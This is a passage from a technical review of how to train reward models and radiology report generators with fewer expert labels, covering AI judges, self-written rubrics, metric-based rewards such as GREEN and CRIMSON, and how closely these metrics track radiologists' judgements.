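It's also unclear how much the selection itself contributed. Xu and colleagues report that their method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. As they describe it, though, the random version only mixed human labels into GPT-4o's, without repeating the human labels or dropping doubtful AI labels as their method did.

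Those two steps were essential. Starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. When the researchers removed both steps but still selected the pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%. A fair comparison would apply the same two steps to randomly chosen human labels.

Pairs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so with real experts the method would send a designer many pairs on which other designers disagree. One designer's verdict on such a pair is a poor guide to what the next would choose. Several experts may have to judge each selected pair, which uses up part of the saving. The developer could also let experts answer "no clear difference" and then drop the pair, so that a forced guess doesn't enter the training data four times.

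### Borrowing preferences from text

Another way to reduce the number of expert labels needed is to train a reward model to compare answers in general before training it on many images. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) did this with a reward model that writes out its reasoning and then picks the better output.

Training began with text alone. The model first learned the required format from 40,000 examples with written reasons. Reinforcement learning on 400,000 labelled pairs of texts then raised its average reward, with one point given for naming the preferred text and one for following the format.

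A second stage used about 19,000 pairs involving images or video, but replaced each image or video with a caption by GPT-5 so that the model could practise on visual tasks while reading only text. To link the captions to the images, the researchers had the model write several explanations for each captioned pair. They kept the highest-confidence explanation that agreed with the majority verdict, then trained the model to produce the same caption and explanation from the image. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with the actual images and videos.

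An 8-billion-parameter model reached 75.9% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, which tests how well models judge answers to questions about images. A similar model trained on the same visual pairs without the earlier stages reached 66.6%. For judging generated images, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.7%, although a reward model that returns only a score reached 72.3% with the same visual data.

Removing the text stage lowered the VL-RewardBench score from 75.9% to 68.8%, the largest drop from removing any single stage. Without the final stage of real visual comparisons, the model still scored 72.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from text. Wang and colleagues also report substantial improvements with only 5,000 pairs in the final stage.

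It is less clear which abilities carried over. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 18.2 points on general questions but only 3.7 on detecting hallucinations, which depends heavily on recognising what is in the image. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose by only 5.8 points on general questions but 15.1 on detecting hallucinations.

All the visual data were general-purpose, so the study doesn't show that the method works for specialised images. Medicine has plenty of text from which a model could learn how doctors weigh one finding against another, but the caption stage works only if the captions mention the decisive detail. If GPT-5 describes a cell as round and purple but omits its chromatin pattern, training on those captions won't teach the reward model to check it. The approach reduces the number of expert labels needed, but not to a few hundred, and many expert panels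 couldn't supply even 5,000 visual comparisons.

### Criteria that a model writes for itself

MAGIC still needed a dermatologist to write the checklists. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a model infer the criteria from examples of people's choices. The model receives a request and two images, with the preferred one marked, and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria that would explain the preference. It does this five times for each pair.

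A second call to a model checks whether applying each list leads to the marked choice. If it doesn't, the model revises the list up to five times and discards it if it still fails. About 87% of lists pass at the first attempt and fewer than 4% are discarded. A language model merges the remaining lists into one organised set of criteria, which an AI judge uses for all new comparisons. The paper reports that 100 labelled pairs were enough.

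That figure would suit an expert panel well, and inferring criteria from choices might capture standards that experts apply but cannot state. But the check is weak because it tests each list on the pair that produced it, so a plausible but false reason can pass. If a pathologist preferred a cell because of its chromatin, the model might list the colour of the cytoplasm as the reason, and the verifier would accept this as long as the preferred cell also had the better colour. A developer with 100 expert comparisons could derive the criteria from 70 and test them on the other 30, then ask the expert to strike out any wrong criteria.

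The source of the 100 labels is also unclear. The paper says they came from ShareGPT-4o-Image, but it describes that collection as images made by GPT-4o, without mentioning any human comparisons.

The criteria raised AI judges' agreement with human labels by 1.7 to 6.3 points on four test sets. On one of them, from Human Preference Dataset v3, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement rose from 76.6% to 78.3%. HPSv3, a reward model trained on over a million of that dataset's comparisons, reached 76.9%. So a strong general judge nearly matched it without the criteria, at least on everyday images.

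The criteria did little to stop the judges from favouring an image because of its position. Without the criteria, Gemini matched the human choice on 91.7% of pairs in the original order, but on only 61.5% with the images swapped. With them, it matched on 92.2% and 64.4%, so its choice still depended on the order for at least 27.8% of pairs.

Adding a fixed set of human-selected examples, each with a written reason for the preference, worked much better. The gap between the two orders fell from 27.8 points to 8.9, and average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. This may be the most useful result for a team with a few hours of expert time, since it suggests using some of that time to explain examples. But 90.8% is remarkably high for a dataset whose professional artists agreed with one another only 80% of the time. The test pairs may have been clearer than the ones the artists judged. The result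 needs independent replication, preferably in a study that also reports how many examples the judge received.

The researchers also used the judge to train image generators. The generator made two images for each request, and the winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −0.1. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the generator based on these rewards. FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects appear correctly. Unlike MAGIC, this method always gives one image the full reward, even if both images of a cell are medically impossible.

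In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without human labels. For each question about an image, video or sound, a stronger and a weaker model each write an answer. GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from ByteDance, then score both answers and explain their scores in terms of fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The researchers drop any pair on which the two judges prefer different answers or give very different scores. The reward model trained on the remaining 41,000 pairs matched the reference labels on 80.2% of video comparisons and 66.8% of audio ones.

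These headings are the same for every subject, so a judge checking "Accuracy" has no description of what a mistake looks like in a bone marrow cell. Requiring two judges to agree removes errors that only one of them makes. But if neither recognises a malformed nucleus, they can agree on the wrong answer, and that preference pair will look like one of the most reliable in the dataset.

Neither study tested specialist content. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* covers general image generation and editing, and Kong and colleagues built their dataset from sources such as everyday videos, cooking clips and recordings of common sounds.

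### Auditing a judge that may not know the field

All four approaches can fail because an AI judge lacks the knowledge the experts were hired for. A checklist supplies some of it, but the judge still has to recognise what each item describes. In Sci-VBench, non-experts with an expert's guide agreed with experts on scientific correctness more than an AI judge with the same guide did. In TASTE, AI judges barely beat chance at predicting designers' preferences, even with an explanation of the criterion.

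Experts usually guard against this by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts from time to time, which works well if the audit is designed to find the right errors. The sample has to include verdicts the judge gave with high confidence, because nobody will otherwise check them. The experts should record their own verdicts before seeing the judge's, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't influence them. A second expert should review some of the same cases, because a disagreement with the judge could be the first expert's mistake.

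The number of verdicts an expert needs to check depends on how specific the question is. If an expert checks 60 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. But this is an average, so with 20 skin conditions, the judge could be wrong about every image of one condition and still have an overall error rate of 5%. To rule that out, the expert would need to check some images of each condition. Checking 60 per condition would mean 1,200 checks, but a dozen per condition would be enough to reveal a judge that fails completely on one of them.

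A single audit at the start isn't enough, because training changes what the generator produces. It may begin to produce images that GPT-4o rates highly but a dermatologist would not, and such images may have been rare when the experts first checked. The developer should have experts score samples from several points in training. If the average score from GPT-4o keeps rising while the average from the experts stalls, the generator has begun to over-optimise the reward and training should stop.

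The studies here include only parts of such an audit. *Doctor Approved* reports expert scores for the finished images but doesn't compare them directly with GPT-4o's. *RLTHF* checks AI labels that look easy, which is the right place to look for consistent errors. But it samples less than 0.1% of the data, which is at most about 40 pairs from the quarter of HH-RLHF used in training. Even if all 40 labels were correct, the true error rate could still be 7%.

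Kong and colleagues audited a small random sample of the pairs on which their two AI judges disagreed. Since they had already excluded those pairs from training, the audit could show whether they were discarding useful data, but not whether the judges had agreed on wrong answers in the 41,000 pairs they kept. Sci-VBench comes closest to what a developer needs, because it compares an AI judge with people from the relevant discipline on the same videos, one criterion at a time. However, its experts were mostly students, and it tested the judge only once, on generators that had not been trained to score well with it.

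## Training report generators without asking radiologists each time

Radiologists write a report on every X-ray or scan they read, so hospital archives hold huge numbers of images paired with reports. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 227,835 examinations with their reports. A developer can score a generated report against the archived one for the same image without asking a radiologist to judge it.

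A report generator takes an image and writes the report. In ordinary training, it learns to reproduce archived reports word by word. Its reports soon sound like a radiologist's, but the loss gives every word the same weight, whether or not the word changes the finding. "There is no pneumothorax" and "there is a pneumothorax" (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) differ by one word, as do two harmless variations on saying that the heart looks normal. Preference training can instead score the report as a whole.

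### Scoring a report against the archived one

The score comes from a metric, a program that compares the generated report with the radiologist's (the reference). None of the metrics described here uses the image. BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much wording the two reports share, while BERTScore uses a language network to compare the words by meaning. CheXbert reads each report and fills in 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and support devices, and the overlap between the two sets of labels gives an F1 score. RadGraph extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them. RadCliQ combines several of these metrics, and lower values are better. GREEN uses a language model to list matching findings and clinically significant errors, and returns a score from 0 to 1.

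In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such scores to make preference pairs because radiologists' comparisons would have cost too much. CheXagent, an existing chest X-ray model, wrote four reports for each of 80,000 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, and a metric scored each report against the reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring reports for each examination became a preference pair, as with JAM's songs. The researchers then trained CheXagent on the pairs with DPO and four related methods.

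Researchers built one set of preference pairs with GREEN and another with BERTScore, then checked the results with CheXbert, which they had not used to choose any pairs. Training with DPO raised CheXagent's average F1 from 47.9 to 51.4 with the GREEN pairs and to 53.7 with the BERTScore pairs. BERTScore's larger gain is surprising because it has no built-in medical knowledge. The newer CheXagent-2 started at 55.1 and changed much less, rising to 56.4 with GREEN and slipping to 55.0 with BERTScore.

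A radiologist also colour-coded the correct and incorrect statements in reports on three cases. In one, the original CheXagent-2 had missed fluid around both lungs, which the trained version found. The markings seemed to favour GREEN over BERTScore, but three cases are too few to be sure. Hein and colleagues say the study needs a thorough evaluation by radiologists to be complete.

The same recipe works with other scans. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) applies it to CT reports, with GREEN choosing the pairs for DPO.

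### From pairs to rewards

Several later studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses every sampled report and needs no pairs. The generator writes a group of reports for one image and the metric gives each a reward. Training then raises the probability of the reports that beat the group's average and lowers that of the others, in proportion to

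advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four reports receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32 give the same advantages. A tiny difference in the metric, even one that is only noise, can therefore change the generator as much as a large one.

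In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained RadVLM, a chest X-ray model, in this way, with eight reports per image and RadCliQ as the reward. Its CheXbert F1 score rose from 49.0 to 57.0 and its GREEN score from 29.1 to 32.7, both out of 100. The GREEN gain is the better evidence because the RadCliQ reward already includes a comparison of CheXbert's output. Reports also became shorter on average, so extra length can't explain the higher GREEN score.

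The researchers gave the same training to Qwen3-VL, a general model without RadVLM's supervised training on X-rays. It then did better than the original RadVLM on BERTScore, RadGraph and RadCliQ. But it scored 22.3 against RadVLM's 30.5 on the version of CheXbert F1 that gives rare and common abnormalities equal weight. The reward seems to have made the model better at writing typical reports than at spotting unusual findings.

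Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, used CheXbert F1 as the reward to target diagnosis directly. They raised the model's F1 from 0.385 after ordinary training to 0.516 using only a fifth of the available examinations. They chose examinations for which ten sampled reports led to different CheXbert labels, since a group of reports with identical rewards provides no training signal. They also gave more weight to the words that most affected CheXbert's labels.

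There are three reasons to be careful with this result. First, CheXbert supplied both the reward and the headline score. Second, the researchers froze the language part of the model during ordinary training and unfroze it for reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from training more of the network. Third, the version trained on a fifth of the data matched the full version only on CheXbert, and scored lower on GREEN (0.258 against 0.311) and RadGraph (0.231 against 0.289). Plain GRPO on a fifth of the data, without the special weighting or selection, had a slightly lower F1 (0.502) but scored higher on both GREEN and RadGraph.

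### Separating the facts from the style

An even simpler way to make a pair is to treat the archived report as preferred and the generator's own report as rejected. The two texts then differ in style as well as in facts, and DPO doesn't distinguish between these differences, so a generator could lower the loss by copying a hospital's usual phrases.

In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) remove the stylistic difference. A program extracts the medical terms from both reports and lists which findings match, which the generator invented, which it missed, and which it wrongly called present or absent. GPT-4o then uses this list to correct the generator's report, keeping as much of its wording as possible. The corrected version becomes the preferred output.

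They also look for a second X-ray that the generator's mistaken report would describe correctly. The corrected report should be preferred for the first X-ray, and the mistaken report for the second. The generator can't match both preferences by learning that one report is always better, so it has to use the images.

The full method raised the CheXbert F1 of RADAR, a strong existing generator, from 0.627 to 0.654. When the researchers used the raw archived reports instead of the corrected ones, the F1 was about 0.64, although word overlap with the references was slightly higher. This would be expected if the generator had learned style from the raw reports at the expense of facts.

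The list of errors was essential. In a test, rewriting without it lowered F1 to 0.615, below the score before training. The Apple researchers in the interface study faced a similar risk when a language model carried out designers' comments and nobody checked the result. Here the rewrite can at least be checked against the archived report.

### Reports that grew or shrank to suit the metric

Reward over-optimisation was unusually easy to see in these experiments because it made the reports longer. CheXagent's reports averaged 55.8 words before preference training, close to the 58.4-word average of the radiologists' own reports. When Hein and colleagues picked the DPO settings with the best GREEN score, the average rose to 140.2 words. Most of the additional text repeated findings already in the report.

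The preferred and rejected reports in GREEN's pairs differed in average length by only 6.9%, so training greatly magnified a small bias. However, the size of the bias doesn't predict the damage. For CheXagent-2 the difference was 19.3%, but its reports grew only from 46.8 to 60.9 words. They were shorter than the references before training, so some of the growth was probably useful.

The researchers' remedy was a length-controlled score,

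LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(v, 1),

where v is the number of words in the generated report divided by the number in the reference. A report with a GREEN score of 0.40 keeps it at the reference's length or below, but drops to 0.20 at twice that length. Choosing the settings by this score brought the DPO version down to 68.7 words. Limited computing power kept the researchers from making new pairs, so the training data still contained the original bias.

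Gundersen and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they compared four rewards on RadVLM. Higher is better in every column of the table except the last, which gives average length.

| Reward used in training | RadGraph | CheXbert F1 | BERTScore | GREEN | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 53.3 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 61.6 | 33.1 | 206 |
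| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 59.2 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph | 20.1 | 34.1 | 48.8 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training with RadGraph as the reward raised the RadGraph score slightly, cut the reports to less than half their length and made every other metric worse. Training with the other three rewards improved every metric. Length may account for a little of the BERTScore and GLEU versions' GREEN scores. Their reports are longer than the RadCliQ version's, but about as long as the untrained model's.

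The other three rewards all raised the RadGraph score more than RadGraph itself did, probably because training used the metric's "complete" variant and evaluation used one that gives partial credit. The score on the "complete" variant may therefore have risen much more than the table shows, which would make this a clearer case of over-optimisation.

RadCliQ includes RadGraph but still worked well, probably because its other parts prevented the shortcut. One of them is BERTScore, which gives a low score to a report that leaves out half of what the radiologist wrote. GLEU, a simple measure of word overlap from machine translation, may have been such a good reward for the same reason. It doesn't use any medical knowledge, but very short or repetitive reports can't easily score well on it.

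Lu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. With CheXbert F1 as the only reward, diagnosis improved, but BLEU-4 fell from 0.094 before reinforcement learning to 0.046. CheXbert F1 depends only on the 14 labels that CheXbert assigns to a report, so it doesn't penalise bad writing that leaves those labels unchanged. Adding a small reward for word overlap in a second phase restored BLEU-4 to 0.097 without lowering F1.

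### "Radiologists' preferences" without radiologists

Some of these papers say they match the preferences of radiologists. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, note that some radiologists may care more about fluency and others about clinical accuracy. Their generator takes a set of weights along with the image, so a user can choose the balance without retraining it. With weights p₁ and p₂ that add up to one, the reward on MIMIC-CXR is

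reward = p₁ × BLEU-1 + p₂ × CheXbert F1.

No radiologist chose the weights, compared any reports or judged the results. BLEU-1, used here as a proxy for fluency, counts the words a report shares with the reference, and radiologists seem very unlikely to ask for more overlap.

The weights do have some effect. Moving all the weight from BLEU-1 to F1 lowered BLEU-1 from 0.416 to 0.392 and raised F1 from 0.316 to 0.353. (The paper's text gives the F1 rise as 0.363 to 0.436, but those are the precision figures.) Xiao and colleagues list the BLEU-1 of 0.416 and the F1 of 0.353 together when they compare their method with others, although no single setting achieved both. On a smaller dataset, where the second reward was ROUGE-L, moving all the weight to it raised ROUGE-L only from 0.413 to 0.415, which is too little for a reader to notice.

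*Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) also describes its weights as radiologists' "inherently heterogeneous and multi-objective inclination", but it uses metrics rather than radiologists to choose the better report in each comparison. Adjustable weights could be useful if someone first asked radiologists which reports they wanted.

### How closely the metrics follow radiologists

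Researchers check a metric by comparing its scores for a set of reports with radiologists' judgements of the same reports. In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) did this for eight older metrics and a new one, also called CRIMSON. The new metric uses GPT-5.2 to list the abnormal findings in both reports, match them, and weight each error by its clinical importance.

Their first test used 50 cases from ReXVal, an existing dataset in which six radiologists had counted the clinically significant errors in generated reports. Each case has four candidate reports, so each metric has four correlations. The table gives the lowest and highest absolute values of Kendall's tau for each metric and lists the studies that trained on it.

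| Metric | Kendall's tau with radiologists' error counts | Used in training by |
|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ | 0.12–0.35 | Gundersen and colleagues |
| CheXbert | 0.18–0.46 | Lu and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues |
| BLEU | 0.13–0.52 | Lu and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues |
| RadGraph | 0.41–0.64 | Gundersen and colleagues |
| BERTScore | 0.46–0.58 | Hein and colleagues, Gundersen and colleagues |
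| ROUGE-L | 0.54–0.67 | Xiao and colleagues |
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 | Hein and colleagues, *μ²Tokenizer* |
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 | None of these |

CheXbert does poorly, yet most of these studies use it as their main evidence of clinical accuracy. CheXbert can record that a report mentions a fracture, but not which rib is fractured.

RadCliQ's low rank is puzzling. Gundersen and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found that it matched experts better than its component metrics did, but here it ranks below BERTScore, one of those components. Different software versions might explain the conflict. With 50 cases, the margins of error are also wide, often 0.15 or more either way, so the test can't separate CRIMSON from GREEN. Tau rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 when the researchers used CRIMSON's severity-weighted error count instead of its final score, but GREEN's plain error count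 reached 0.71 to 0.80.

The test also doesn't measure how well a metric compares several reports on the same patient, which is what training requires. Each correlation is calculated across reports on 50 different patients, so a metric can do well by giving lower scores when a patient is hard to report on. This may be why RadGraph was a disastrous reward despite its respectable correlation, while RadCliQ was a good one despite its poor correlation. In addition, none of the reports came from a generator that had been trained to score well on the metric.

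The second test, RadJudge, has 30 small problems in which three cardiothoracic radiologists (specialists in the chest) agreed on the right order of the reports. CRIMSON solved all 30, GREEN 10 and the other metrics between 2 and 8. The problems favour CRIMSON because they cover the principles the team designed it on, such as ignoring normal findings and allowing for the patient's age. Where the radiologists thought two reports equivalent, a metric also had to score them within 0.01 of each other, which is easy for a metric that counts errors but very hard for one that measures word similarity.

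RadPref, the third test, is the closest to a preference dataset. It has 100 cases, each with an archived report and two candidate reports. Some candidates came from a medical AI model, some were reports on other patients, and some were archived reports that a language model had altered. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). For each case, the researchers then compared the difference between the two candidates' ratings with the difference between their scores on the metric.

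The paper reports that, by these correlations, CRIMSON matched the radiologists' ratings better than the other metrics did and came close to the radiologists' agreement with one another. This is encouraging because RadPref compares two candidate reports for the same patient. But a candidate written about a different patient is often obviously worse, which raises agreement. Telling apart eight reports that one generator wrote about one image is harder. Baharoon and colleagues didn't train a generator on CRIMSON, so we don't know what shortcuts it would reward. For example, it gives no credit for normal findings, so a generator might stop mentioning that there is no pneumothorax, even when the patient's doctor had asked about one.

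### What an archived report cannot supply

An archived report records what one radiologist saw, but not how much harm an error in each part would cause. CRIMSON weights findings by this harm, using a guide that the researchers developed with cardiothoracic radiologists. Urgent findings have a weight of 1, non-urgent findings that change treatment have 0.5, minor findings have 0.25, and harmless findings that are normal for the patient's age have 0.

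For a report with some abnormality to find, and as long as the result is not negative, the score is

score = (credit for matched findings − weight of invented findings) / total weight of the reference's findings.

A matched finding of weight w earns w × w / (w + e), where e is 0.5 times the number of significant mistakes about it, such as naming the wrong side of the body. Suppose the reference lists a tension pneumothorax, an emergency with a weight of 1, and a moderate amount of fluid around the lung, with a weight of 0.5. The total weight is 1.5.

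| Generated report | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the fluid, misses the pneumothorax | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Finds the pneumothorax, misses the fluid | 1 / 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Finds both, but invents a lung nodule | (1.5 − 0.5) / 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Finds both, but puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side | (0.67 + 0.5) / 1.5 | 0.78 |

A metric that counts all errors equally would give the first two reports the same score, although the first could lead to the patient's death. CRIMSON scores them differently, but it gives its highest score to the report with the pneumothorax on the wrong side, which could lead a hurried doctor to treat the healthy lung. The researchers argue for partial credit because a radiologist will check the draft, and a draft that mentions the problem at least directs attention to it. That makes sense for a draft, but it would be a bad rule for a report sent to the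 ward without that check.

The formula also treats missing a finding and inventing one as equally bad if they have the same weight. F1 does something similar by default. In the final model of Lu and colleagues, recall rose from 0.386 to 0.614 while precision rose only from 0.441 to 0.493, so the model caught many more of the labelled findings, but about half of what it reported was not in the reference. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on who reads the report next and how much harm a false alarm does, and clinicians have to provide that information.

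Archived reports are also sometimes incomplete, because radiologists differ in whether they mention harmless changes such as a tortuous aorta, and they sometimes miss findings. If the generator reports a real nodule that the radiologist overlooked, every metric that checks for invented findings will count it as an error. A radiologist comparing the reports alongside the image could see that the nodule was real.

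The opposite problem arises when the radiologist had information the generator lacks. Reports often compare an X-ray with an earlier one that the generator never receives, so it can learn to call findings "stable" without any basis. Hein and colleagues' trained model used the word twice in the case with fluid around both lungs. Gundersen and colleagues removed such comparisons from their test reports, a sensible precaution for any generator that receives only one image.

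### Would radiologists' own comparisons work better?

Radiologists who take part in this research usually do so after training is over. For *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), a radiologist with 15 years of experience compared reports generated before and after DPO for 100 examinations. The radiologist preferred the new report in 33 cases and the old one in 7, and rated the other 60 as ties. If there were no real preference, a split this uneven among the 40 decided cases would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. This is good evidence of an improvement that at least one radiologist could see, although it made no difference in most cases.

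*DobicVLM* (2026) trains with GRPO on rewards that a program calculates. Two radiologists and two other doctors in Nigeria rated anonymised reports on five criteria, but these ratings too were used only for evaluation.

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that trained a report generator on radiologists' own comparisons or corrections of its reports. The search may have missed one, and companies may have done this privately. Without such a result to compare with the gains from metrics, we can't say whether 1,000 comparisons by radiologists would improve a generator more than 80,000 pairs chosen using BERTScore.

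The time radiologists would need explains much of the gap. If a radiologist took two minutes to compare two reports with the image, 80,000 pairs would take almost 2,700 hours. Collecting corrections could take less extra time in a hospital that already used a generator for drafts, because radiologists would have to correct the drafts anyway. Each draft and its corrected version would form a preference pair with the same style and different facts, which is what Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to produce. The radiologist would also have seen the image. But a busy radiologist might miss a plausible mistake, and training would then treat it as approved.

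In a smaller study, two radiologists could each compare 300 pairs of reports from the generator that a developer intends to train, with the image in front of them. This would take about ten hours each. The developer could then see which metric most often matches their choices on the kind of pairs that training will use, and repeat part of the test after training to check whether it still does.
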